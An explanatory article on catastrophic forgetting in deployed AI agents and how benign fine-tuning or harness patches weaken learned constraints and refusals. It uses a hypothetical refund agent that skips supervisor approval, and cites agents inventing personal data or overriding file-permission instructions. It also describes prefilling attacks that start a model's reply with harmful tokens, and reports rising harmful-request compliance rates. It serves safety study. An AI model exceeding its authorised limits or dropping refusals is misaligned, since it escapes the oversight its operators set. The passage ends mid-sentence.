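# Catastrophic forgetting in deployed AI agents, and why one-off patches can erode earlier constraints

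## How a deployed agent changes, and what it can forget

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when new learning causes a large loss of previously learned behaviour. Cognitive scientists described it around 1990 in small neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting numbers called weights. The problem now also concerns AI agents, systems that use software tools to act over several steps, such as looking up an order, checking it and paying a refund. Most agents combine a large language model with a harness, meaning everything around the model that shapes its behaviour, including written instructions, memory, tools and workflow.

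Companies keep changing agents after release, often through patches, which alter the model, the harness or the rules to fix one observed failure. A patch can fix that failure and still damage something the agent used to do correctly. Damage to a permission boundary, a limit on what the agent may do without authorisation, is particularly easy to miss because the agent may reach that limit only once in a hundred requests.

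### A refund agent

An online retailer's customer-service agent might answer questions about orders and pay refunds, but need a supervisor's approval before refunding more than $500. BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows* reports that OpenAI advises developers to have agents pass high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to a human.

After release, the retailer connects a second payment tool, which sends money to a bank account instead of reversing a card charge. It then opens the shop to business buyers, whose orders often total thousands of dollars. Finally, it adopts a new refund rule that raises the approval limit to $2,000 for business buyers and leaves it at $500 for everyone else. The agent's setting is therefore non-stationary, meaning that its tools, users and requirements change over time.

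### What can change after release

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as an architecture that connects a model, a context (instructions and memory) and a set of tools. Under this definition, the agent's policy, which maps what it observes to what it does, depends on both the model and the context. Adding one sentence to the instructions can therefore change the policy without changing any weights. A deployed agent usually also has a rule set, written or coded, that defines which actions it may take.

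| Part | A change to the refund agent | Can the retailer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training on conversations with business buyers, or a move to the supplier's newer model | Yes, while the old weights remain available. Removing one lesson and keeping the later ones is much harder |
| Instructions | A new paragraph on business refunds | Yes, by restoring the earlier text |
| Memory | A saved note that business buyers dislike waiting | Partly. Staff can delete a note, but cannot recover details that a summary left out unless they kept the original |
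| Tools | The bank-transfer tool | The connection, yes. Money already sent may not come back |
| Workflow | Removal of a step that checks the order history | Yes, by restoring the earlier version |
| Rule set | The $2,000 limit for business buyers | Yes, though refunds paid in the meantime stand |

Undoing one change can also fail because other parts have since adapted to it. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 deployed systems. They found that prompts and surrounding code become tied to a particular model's behaviour, so a newer model can break a working agent. Some teams therefore keep an old model running beside the new one. They also report that 70% of production agents use off-the-shelf models without tuning the weights. The weights behind those agents change when the operator moves to the supplier's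 next model, and the operator's own patches go into the harness.

Evidence on how often people edit the harness comes mostly from coding agents, whose instruction files are in public repositories. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that developers had modified 59% to 67% of these files in more than one commit (a saved set of changes). *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (Voria, Cannavale and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work that describes small, incremental edits about what the software should do, with few statements of qualities such as security. But *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) found that most files have few modifications and a single maintainer. These findings are compatible, since a file with only two or three edits fits both descriptions. They suggest that agents with long histories of patches exist but are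 not typical, at least among coding projects.

Changes to the harness alone can have measurable effects. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who held the model fixed across 35 releases of a harness. The agent came to process over 70% more tokens (pieces of text) per task, with no significant gain in the share of tasks it solved. This loss of efficiency involves no forgetting. But in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report losses of earlier abilities through changes to workflow, skills and tools, weights, and memory alike.

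### The discovery of catastrophic forgetting

Before 1989, researchers were familiar with the idea that new learning disturbs old learning, but they expected the effect to be mild. Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task would have effects on earlier tasks that mostly cancel out.

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes how McCloskey and Cohen tested this in 1989 with simple arithmetic. They first trained a network on the 17 sums that add one to a single digit, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the 17 sums that add two. Within one to five rounds, its accuracy on the old sums fell to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right. *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) reports similarly rapid losses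 in networks that had to distinguish studied items from new ones.

The network forgot because it learned the two sets of facts one after the other, not because it was too small to hold both. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that the same network can learn two tasks when training mixes examples of both. French traces the forgetting to the single set of weights that all the network's knowledge shares, which also lets a network generalise to cases it has never seen.

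French also describes two findings that limit how far the arithmetic result generalizes. Hetherington and Seidenberg showed that a network that seemed to have lost everything could often relearn it very quickly, so some of the old structure had survived, although later work found cases of deeper loss. McRae and Hetherington found that the interference disappeared when they first trained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain. Large language models start with an enormous amount of such prior training, so nobody should expect a modern agent to drop from 100% to zero after a few examples. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, a report by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues on an October 2025 seminar, records the participants' view that pretraining changes the problem, and that forgetting in large models is less visible and much more expensive to measure. Testing an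 updated model can cost more than updating it.

The stability-plasticity trade-off underlies all of this. A learning system needs plasticity to take in new information and stability to retain what it has learned, and methods that increase one often reduce the other. A completely stable refund agent would keep sending $600 business refunds to a supervisor after the new rule had made that unnecessary. If the agent were too plastic, it might learn the $2,000 limit from business cases and apply it to households as well. The retailer wants the agent's behavior to change only for business customers, but their requests look much like those from households.

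### Measuring what an agent has lost

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, proposed what has become a standard measure. Forgetting on a task is the best score the model reached on it at any earlier stage, minus its present score:

forgetting = max(a₁, …, aₖ₋₁) − aₖ

Here aₖ is the score on that task after the k-th stage of training. In their example, a model scores 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 on one task over four stages, so its forgetting is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Comparing the last score with the first would give only 0.2 and miss the improvement at the second stage. A negative value means later training helped. Chaudhry and colleagues also measure the opposite failure, intransigence, as the gap on the newest task between a model trained on all the data together and the model trained in sequence.

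The next table applies the forgetting measure to the refund agent. The scores are invented, in per cent.

| Test set | At release | After the payment tool | After training on business buyers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order questions | 80 | 84 | 92 | −8 |
| Delivery complaints | 78 | 80 | 90 | −10 |
| Small refunds | 82 | 88 | 94 | −6 |
| Household refunds above $500: asks for approval | 96 | 98 | 80 | 18 |
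| Average | 84 | 87.5 | 89 | −1.5 |

The agent now skips approval for one in five large household refunds, up from one in fifty, but the averages don't show this. The average score rises with every update, and the average of the forgetting column is slightly negative, which on its own would suggest that the agent had lost nothing. Van de Ven and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a model that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as a model with those scores reversed.

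The boundary carries even less weight in live use than the one-quarter share it has in the table. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests a week, and 100 of them are household refunds above the limit. The fall from 98% to 80% produces 18 more unauthorised refunds a week but lowers the overall share of correctly handled requests by only 0.18 percentage points. Ordinary weekly variation could easily hide a change that small.

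The choice of score can make matters worse. A customer who receives $900 immediately is probably satisfied, so a measure based on resolved complaints would count the breach as a success. According to Pan and colleagues, 75% of teams do without formal benchmarks and rely on expert feedback or on A/B testing, in which different users get different versions and the team compares the outcomes. An A/B test that counts satisfied customers could favour the version that skips approval.

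A permission boundary therefore needs its own test set and pass mark, and the set cannot be tiny. An agent that breaks the rule in 5% of cases has about a 36% chance of passing all 20 cases in a test set of 20 independent cases.

### Four explanations for one refund

Suppose that, after all these changes, the retailer's log contains a $1,200 refund that no supervisor approved. This apparent forgetting has four possible explanations, which call for different repairs.

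Later training may have weakened the agent's tendency to ask for approval. An engineer can check this by running the old and new weights many times on the same conversation with the same instructions, because outputs vary by chance. If the old weights reliably produce a request for approval and the new ones do not, the agent has forgotten in the strict sense.

An agent can also lose an instruction without any change to its weights. A language model works from a limited amount of text, and in a long conversation the harness may cut or summarise the earlier parts. If the $500 instruction drops out, or loses its influence among thousands of other words, the result is context loss. Putting the instruction back should restore the behaviour. The terminology can be confusing because *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses "catastrophic forgetting" for a constraint that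 an agent loses during one long task, with no training involved. The paper's suggested remedy, tracking constraints explicitly, suits that problem but would do little for weights that have changed.

The agent may have handled the refund correctly. If the buyer was a business, the refund fell under the new $2,000 limit. An old test that requires approval above $500 will still report a regression (a case the agent handled correctly before a change and wrongly after it), even though the fault is in the test. Mundt argued at the October 2025 seminar that continual learning cannot only add knowledge, because some knowledge goes out of date and needs revision. In this case, someone has to update the tests along with the rule.

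The remaining possibility is that the agent never followed the rule reliably. Wang and colleagues describe a web agent that was told "do not invent personal info" but entered a made-up name and email address in a contact form, which they attribute to a false assumption. Another agent, told to change file permissions "except those of mine", changed them all, which they attribute to a misunderstood instruction. If the refund agent asked for approval only 80% of the time on the day of its release and does the same today, its performance is poor but has not declined. Forgetting is measured by subtracting the current score from the score before the update, so nobody can tell whether the agent forgot the rule without that earlier score.

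A single failure can have several of these causes at once, and Wang and colleagues let their categories overlap for that reason.

### Learned and enforced constraints

So far the $500 limit has held only because the model tends to follow it. That makes it a learned constraint, whether the tendency comes from training on refund cases or from a general tendency to follow written instructions. An enforced constraint is applied by software outside the model, whatever the model outputs. Only a learned constraint can be forgotten in the strict sense, because retraining the model does not change the code that applies an enforced one.

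Enforced constraints for agents are commercially available. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that intercepts an agent's requests to use tools and checks each one against a set of rules before allowing or denying access. ("Policy" is AWS's name for these rules, not an agent's policy in the technical sense.) The check runs outside the agent's code, and AWS states that it works the same way however the developer built the agent.

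AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains an example similar to the refund agent. The requirement is that only a user named John may process refunds, and only refunds of $500 or less. But the coded rule permits only amounts below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The slip is harmless here, but it shows that a coding mistake can make the enforced constraint differ from the intended one. The rule also checks each request separately, so without a limit on the total, it would allow three refunds of $400 but refuse a single refund of $1,200.

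According to AWS's security blog, the enforcement covers tool traffic that passes through its gateway, which blocks everything that no rule permits. If the retailer connects the new bank-transfer tool through the gateway, the agent can't use it until someone writes a rule for it. If a developer connects the tool directly to the agent, the old limit still applies to card refunds but not to bank transfers. The agent has forgotten nothing in that case, but only what the model has learned about asking first can prevent an unapproved $1,200 transfer.

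## Theory: why learning something new damages an old constraint

A learned constraint shares its weights with everything else the refund agent has learned, so training on any other task can weaken it. The damage depends on the direction of the weight change as well as its size.

### The cost of one update

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. The old loss, L, is the loss on everything the refund agent has already learned. A patch that retrains the agent on bank transfers reduces a different loss, the one on the new examples.

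Yu and colleagues work out what one step of such training does to the old loss. The step moves the weights from w to w − ηg. The gradient g lists how steeply the new loss rises with each weight, so moving against it improves the new task. The learning rate η (eta) is a small positive number that sets how far the weights move. For a smooth function, the slope and curvature at the starting point give a good approximation nearby:

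L(w − ηg) ≈ L(w) − η(∇L)ᵀg + (η²/2)gᵀHg

Here ∇L is the slope of the old loss at the starting weights, and (∇L)ᵀg is positive when the old and new gradients point in broadly the same direction. The matrix H describes the curvature of the old loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. gᵀHg is large when the new training pushes the weights in directions where the old loss curves sharply upwards.

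Yu and colleagues assume that the model starts at a local minimum of the old loss, where no small change to the weights would improve it. The slope there is zero and the middle term disappears:

increase in old loss ≈ (η²/2)gᵀHg

Curvature at a minimum is never negative, so to this approximation the step cannot improve the old behaviour. It worsens that behaviour whenever g has a component in a direction where the old loss curves upwards.

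In an invented example, a model has only two weights and H = diag(4, 0.1), so the old loss curves forty times more sharply along the first weight than along the second. A patch that moves both weights by 0.1 raises the old loss by ½(4 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.0205. An equally long step along the second weight alone raises it by 0.001, about a twentieth as much.

### Why a series of patches costs more

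Suppose the company applies ten patches, each moving both weights by 0.1 in the same direction. The weights end up ten times as far from the minimum as they were after the first patch. Because the loss grows with the square of the distance, the total damage is 2.05, a hundred times that of the first patch.

The extra damage comes from the slope term. After the first patch, the model is no longer at the minimum of the old loss, which now has a slope of (0.4, 0.01). The second patch therefore raises the old loss by 0.0615 (0.041 from the slope and 0.0205 from the curvature), three times as much as the first. The tenth raises it by 0.39, nineteen times as much as the first. If engineers had tested each patch separately on the original model, they would have measured an increase of only 0.0205 every time and missed the greater damage the patches do when applied in series.

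Patches in unrelated directions tend to do less total damage than an aligned series, because one patch may undo part of another's damage. If each of the ten patches moves each weight up or down by 0.1 at random, the slope terms cancel on average and the expected total damage is 0.205, a tenth of the figure for the aligned series. The damage from random patches should be smaller still in large models. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that a random step of length η in a model with n weights does damage of about (η²/2n) times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. In a model with 1,000 weights, with one direction of curvature 4 and 999 of curvature 0.1, a random step as long as the first patch would do damage of only about 0.001.

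But patches aren't random. A company that keeps responding to complaints about slow refunds will probably keep training in related directions. Springer and colleagues describe a further problem within a single training run. Even if the run begins at right angles to the sensitive directions, the curvature of the new loss can change the gradient during training and turn the run towards them. They prove that, under certain conditions, this drift grows with the square of training time. Since the damage grows with the square of the drift, it grows with the fourth power of time early in training. Doubling the length of the run would then multiply the damage by sixteen.

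The two conditions matter more than the exponent. Safety behaviour has to depend on a few sharply curved directions, and the new task's loss has to bend the training path towards them. Springer and colleagues found the concentrated curvature in two small language models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, but did not measure the bending because it would have taken too much computation. They call the loss of safety inevitable, but that is true only when both conditions hold.

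They also tested whether a score based on a version of the quadratic formula could predict which training sets would damage safety. When they retrained all the weights, the score separated the damaging sets from the benign ones, with one exception. It showed no clear relationship with harm under LoRA, which saves computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. An operator could not yet use the score to approve patches.

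Large models are smooth enough for the basic calculation's approximation to hold over short steps. The calculation also assumes that the model starts at a minimum. This is doubtful even for the first patch, because developers usually stop training before the loss has settled, and it is false for later patches. Away from a minimum, the slope term can have either sign, and a patch whose gradient agrees with the old one will improve the old behaviour. The calculation therefore explains how forgetting happens, but it does not imply that every update causes it.

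Yu and colleagues apply the same formula to changes in an agent's harness, meaning its workflow, skills and memory. The formula is only an analogy here, because a paragraph of instructions has no gradient. The argument that harness changes cause forgetting therefore depends on their experiments.

### How a gradual change flips a decision

Loss is an average over many examples, but a permission boundary depends on individual decisions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that for a $900 household refund the model scores "ask for approval" 2.0 higher than "pay now", and that each patch lowers this margin by 0.6. If the margin is the difference between the two options' log probabilities, and these are the only options, the decision changes as follows.

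| Patches applied | Margin | Top choice | Chance of asking if the model picks at random by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | Ask | 88% |
| 1 | 1.4 | Ask | 80% |
| 2 | 0.8 | Ask | 69% |
| 3 | 0.2 | Ask | 55% |
| 4 | −0.4 | Pay | 40% |

An agent that always takes its top choice passes this test after three patches and fails after the fourth. The fourth patch reduced the margin no more than the others did, but engineers would naturally blame it. Removing it would restore the approval request with a margin of only 0.2, and the next similar patch would make the agent fail again. Recording the probabilities would have shown the decline from the start.

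The margin can fall steadily while the loss hardly changes at first. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients from different examples cancel out, but the margin on any one example can still change in proportion to the size of the step. Springer and colleagues likewise argue that the sudden collapses of safety in some experiments reflect underlying damage that grows smoothly.

### Why constraints are exposed

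The gradient g is computed only from the new examples. If the company trains the refund agent on business refunds below $2,000, every example ends in a payment, so nothing in the data counteracts the change when the agent also becomes more likely to pay households. Including a few household cases that end in a request for approval would counteract it, because their loss would rise as soon as the agent began to get them wrong.

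New task data seldom contains such cases, since people usually collect it to teach an agent to complete something. Filtering can make them even rarer. If the company keeps only conversations that ended in a successful refund, it throws away the ones in which the agent correctly stopped.

Rarity also causes methods designed to prevent the damage to miss it. Yu and colleagues analyse updates that penalise moving the weights in directions that matter to old tasks, as elastic weight consolidation does. When the penalty is already strong, doubling it cuts their upper bound on forgetting to a quarter but also roughly halves the update, so the agent learns less. The bound holds only if the penalty covers every direction in which the loss on old tasks curves.

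That requirement is hard to meet for a rule that seldom applies. Suppose approval cases make up 1% of traffic, and one direction has a curvature of 4 on those cases and 0 on the rest. Its average curvature over all traffic is then 0.04, which is less than the 0.1 of the direction that hardly mattered in the earlier illustration. A penalty estimated from ordinary traffic would therefore leave the approval rule almost unprotected. The company would have to measure curvature on the approval cases separately or give them much more weight.

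Safety behaviour may also be stored in an unusually fragile part of the model. Springer and colleagues cite a pruning experiment in which removing the 3% of weights chosen for their role in safety made the model's safety behaviour collapse, while removing a similar share elsewhere left its abilities intact. The experiment tested refusals of harmful requests, and a company's approval rule might be stored differently.

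### Could a better learner avoid forgetting?

The discussion so far concerns ordinary gradient descent. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, ask what any method would need to avoid forgetting altogether. In their framework, each task has a set of acceptable weights, such as all those that keep the error below some limit. The learner sees one task at a time and can carry forward its weights and any other stored information. After each task, an optimal learner must have weights that are acceptable for every task so far, whatever the sequence of tasks.

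They conclude that this problem is generally NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance in a time that grows only moderately with the instance's size. The proof relies on the difficulty of deciding whether two sets of acceptable weights overlap. It requires the possible sets to be varied enough, for instance to include every polytope (a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions). They give the example of a linear model with a cap on its prediction error.

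The linear example is weaker than it looks, because if the learner has kept all its old data, each cap is a simple inequality and linear programming can efficiently find weights that satisfy all of them. Neural networks have far more complicated sets of acceptable weights, so the difficulty may well be real for them. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a company needs a good solution for only one sequence of tasks. Knoblauch and colleagues note that many NP-hard problems have fast approximate methods with guarantees, though nobody had yet derived one for continual learning.

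Knoblauch and colleagues' result about memory has clearer practical consequences. They show that an optimal learner must be able to reconstruct at least one representative of every kind of solution that remains possible, which they call perfect memory. Several sets of weights may handle all past tasks equally well, and the learner cannot know which of them the next task will rule out. If it discards one, it may lose the only one that also works for a later task. The theorem assumes that future tasks can be varied enough to single out any of these solutions.

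No large model has perfect memory in this sense, and real tasks are less varied than the theorem allows. But the result helps explain why replay, which mixes old examples into later training, has tended to work better than penalties on weight changes. Stored examples let the learner check a new solution against the old tasks, while a penalty relies on a guess about where the acceptable solutions lie. The retailer can keep several hundred conversations in which the agent should have asked for approval, without needing to keep everything.

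### The order of tasks

Linear models allow more exact answers. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear model with more weights than any one task needs, so many settings of the weights fit each task perfectly. Training on a new task moves the weights to the nearest setting that fits it. The paper measures forgetting as the average squared error on all tasks so far, scaled so that it cannot exceed 1.

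With two tasks, forgetting depends on the angles between their sets of inputs. The model forgets nothing if every angle is either zero or 90 degrees, meaning that the tasks share a direction completely or have nothing in common there. Forgetting after one pass is worst at 45 degrees, where it can reach 0.125. The retailer's situation is close to this worst case because business and household refunds are similar but not the same.

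Forgetting can be much worse over longer sequences of tasks. Evron and colleagues construct a series in which the model sees each task once and forgets almost everything, even though a single setting of the weights would solve all the tasks. Each task closely resembles the one before it, so no single update moves the weights far towards the common solution. But the last task is nearly at right angles to most of the earlier ones. A long run of small, similar changes can therefore do great damage even if none of them looks drastic.

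Returning to old tasks removes this worst case. Evron and colleagues prove that when tasks recur in a fixed cycle or in random order, forgetting falls towards zero as training continues. Their limit for random orders depends on the number of weights, so it is of little use for large models, but later work has removed that dependence. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) proves an upper limit on forgetting that shrinks in proportion to 1/k^(1/4), where k is the number of training rounds. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) shows that gradually strengthening a penalty on weight changes makes the loss shrink in proportion to 1/k, the best rate any method can guarantee.

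*Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) cites a result from Attia and colleagues that ordinary training in random order leaves a loss of at most 13/√k after k rounds. If the loss cannot exceed 1, this limit is uninformative until there have been more than 169 rounds, and it guarantees a loss below 0.1 only after 16,900 rounds. Few agents will receive that many separate patches.

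Patches don't arrive in random order either. The same paper studies greedy orders, in which each task is chosen by how far it lies from what the model has just learned. It constructs collections of tasks that cause a model to forget catastrophically in a single greedy pass, although random orders cannot. In one demonstration with 999 tasks, the loss on earlier tasks slowly rises as training continues. A team that always fixes the worst current failure is also choosing greedily, but it is unknown whether the same danger applies to language models.

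These theorems also apply to very wide neural networks whose weights barely move during training, because such networks behave almost like linear models. Light fine-tuning of a large model may come close to this condition, but heavy retraining probably doesn't. The theorems also assume that one setting of the weights can satisfy every task. This holds for the refund agent if its conversations reveal whether the buyer is a business. If they don't, or if the company changes the household limit, the old and new examples pair the same request with different actions, and the agent can't keep both behaviours.

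### Losing the ability to learn

An agent that has stopped asking for approval may have to relearn the rule, and its ability to learn can also decline. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart. The tasks did not get harder, and the researchers measured performance only on the current one, so forgetting could not explain a decline. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear model, and sometimes worse. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (2023) reports a fall in accuracy from 89% to 77%.

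Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant to walk while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. A standard reinforcement-learning method adapted worse after each change. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. Keeping the weights small helped in many of the experiments, as did continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a small share of little-used units to random values. These resets might damage a permission boundary, since a unit that matters in only one request in a hundred could look little used.

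Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) later tested smaller models of the same general type, with 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary table. They trained each model repeatedly on a cycle of eight languages and periodically measured how efficiently a copy could learn Vietnamese. The two smallest models got worse from the start, while the others improved at first and then got worse. Three of the models also lost plasticity when trained on a mix of the languages, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause.

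The decline began later in larger models, after about 6.7 times as much training when a model had ten times as many parameters. Extending this trend, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues predict a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and after 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. The first figure fits the results of Jacob Springer and colleagues (2025), whose 1-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining.

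A patch with 10,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each contains only 20 million tokens, and it would take 90,000 such patches to reach 1.8 trillion. Patching alone is therefore unlikely to exhaust a large model's plasticity, though a small model could already be less adaptable after very long pretraining, before the company makes its first change. The effects in the language experiment were also modest, at most a few per cent over much of the training, and differences between languages often obscured them.

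### The case for selective forgetting

Retaining everything may not be desirable. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) argues that an agent with limited computing power should maximise its average reward over the long run. On this view, losing information that will never be useful again is not catastrophic, and keeping it may take up capacity the agent needs for something else.

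One analysis divides an ideal learner's prediction error into forgetting and implasticity. Forgetting is useful information that the learner once held, then lost, and cannot recover from later observations. Implasticity is useful information that the learner observed but never learned. Both count only information that would help with future predictions, so remembering obsolete facts perfectly reduces neither.

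Rice Business Wisdom's *How Does AI Decide What Is Worth Remembering?* describes an experiment in which agents classified handwritten digits as the task kept changing. When tasks never returned, an agent that stored 1,000 past examples did as well as one that stored a million. Under tighter limits on computing, agents with larger memories became less able to learn.

The argument applies directly to the old $500 limit for business buyers, which the refund agent should stop following. It is less convincing as a defence of forgetting during fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues analyse learners that make perfect use of whatever they retain, and they explicitly leave out the problems of gradient descent. A patch can weaken the household rule without any test of whether the rule is still useful. A model with billions of weights is also unlikely to lack room for one approval rule. Limited capacity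 is a more realistic assumption for a memory or skill library with a fixed number of entries.

Average reward also gives rare constraints little protection unless breaches are heavily penalized. If approval cases make up 1% of requests and every mistake carries the same penalty, an agent short of capacity can be expected to give up the approval rule before almost anything else. The penalty for a breach would have to be about a hundred times that for an ordinary mistake for the rule to matter as much as all the other requests together. The company has to set that penalty, because it can't be inferred from how often the cases occur.

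## Training experiments: how harmless updates weaken refusals

Most experiments on this kind of damage measure refusals of harmful requests, which chat models learn late in training and testers can easily count after an update. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model carries out. When the new training data contain nothing harmful, a rise in this rate is a side effect of learning something else.

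### The first results

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on public datasets of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted those that received a 5.

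Training for one pass on Alpaca, a widely used instruction set, raised the share of harmful requests that drew harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. Training on Dolly, a similar set, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% in Llama-2. Training Llama-2 to discuss images raised it from zero to 18.8%.

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more, which fits the theory that damage grows with the size of the weight change. More passes through the data did not always weaken them further. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently weakened more than others.

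### Safety training in the first few words

A little further training can weaken refusals partly because safety training mostly changes how a model begins its replies. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with their base models. When both processed the same harmful answers, their predictions differed mostly over the first few tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the rest of a refusal follows naturally from such an opening. When the researchers made the base model, which had no safety training, start with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

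When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model also produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases. Ordinary safety training includes few examples of recovering from such a start, because people don't normally write responses that begin to help with a crime and then refuse. A model that always opens with a refusal never generates such examples itself.

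Qi and colleagues tested whether these early tokens matter during fine-tuning by penalizing changes to the first five. Ordinary training on dialogue summaries raised Llama-2's attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the penalty, the rate reached only 3.2%. The penalty lowered the summary score slightly, from 51.7 to 50.1. It had a larger effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%.

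A model with shallow safety training can still refuse harmful requests after harmless updates. Gemma-1.1-7B opened its refusals as uniformly as Llama-2 did, but ordinary training on the same harmless datasets never raised its attack success rate above 2.9%.

Developers can also train refusals to extend beyond the first few tokens of a response. The same team trained Llama-2 on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions. Starting the model's response with five harmful tokens then led to a harmful answer in only 2.8% of cases, and the model lost less safety in later harmless fine-tuning. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a standard method of training on preferred and rejected answers still has only a weak effect beyond the opening of a response. A version that presents the training in stages suppressed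 unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens.

### Newer models and different kinds of data

The largest recent test shows that newer models have the same problem. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open chat models on harmless data. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices, with five datasets and three random seeds for each model. Every run used only 1,600 examples. They also retrained all the weights of two models on three of the datasets, for a total of 138 runs.

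The share of harmful requests that the model carried out rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of these runs, including all 18 that retrained every weight. The next table covers the LoRA runs, 15 for each model.

| Model | Harmful requests carried out before training | Runs with a rise of at least 10 points | Harmful requests carried out after those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 9 | 34–59% |
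| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 9 | 23–34% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 9 | 46–92% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 4 | 18–24% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 10 | 12–48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 7 | 13–36% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 9 | 11–22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 9 | 13–22% |

Training on general instructions caused nearly all the weakening. In the main group of seven models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and a set of coding instructions in 15. GSM8K and MedQA, a set of medical questions, usually changed refusals by only a few points. But GSM8K weakened them by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B, which an operator could not have predicted from the dataset.

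The results also depended on the random seed. Runs with the same model and data differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, some seeds passed the 10-point threshold and others did not. A company that retrains its agent with the same recipe therefore still needs to test the new version.

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) reports much greater damage from narrow task data. Llama-3.1-8B carried out 36% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, after training on GSM8K, and 35% after training on MedQA. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, the rate for the same model never exceeded 1.4% after training on either dataset. Different training settings could explain the gap, but the lower figures seem better supported. They come from three seeds and two automatic judges that agreed on 98.7% of the LoRA answers,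 while the *RefusalGuard* tables give single figures and don't show variation across runs. Training on GSM8K also did little harm to Llama-2's refusals in the 2024 experiments. Narrow task data probably does little harm to refusals in most cases and serious harm in a few.

Some harmless patches target refusals directly. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is a common complaint, and an obvious remedy is to train the model to answer the requests it wrongly refused. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) builds training sets of this kind and examines when training on them also makes the model answer harmful requests. The retailer would take a similar risk if it trained the refund agent to stop escalating $50 refunds to a supervisor.

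### Drift in the model's internal representation

Several studies look inside the model to find out why refusals weaken. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Earlier research found that a harmful request normally pushes the hidden state along a few directions that control refusal.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri recorded these directions in a safety-trained model and measured how fine-tuning changed them. In one run on Llama-3.1-8B, the alignment between the hidden states for harmful requests and the refusal directions gradually fell from 0.91 to 0.63 over 1,000 steps (1 is perfect alignment), while the attack success rate rose from 7% to 41%. The refusal directions also rotated, and the remaining refusal signal became distorted, with 53% of it concentrated in one direction, up from 31%.

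Two things that change together need not be cause and effect, so the researchers added a penalty to the training loss:

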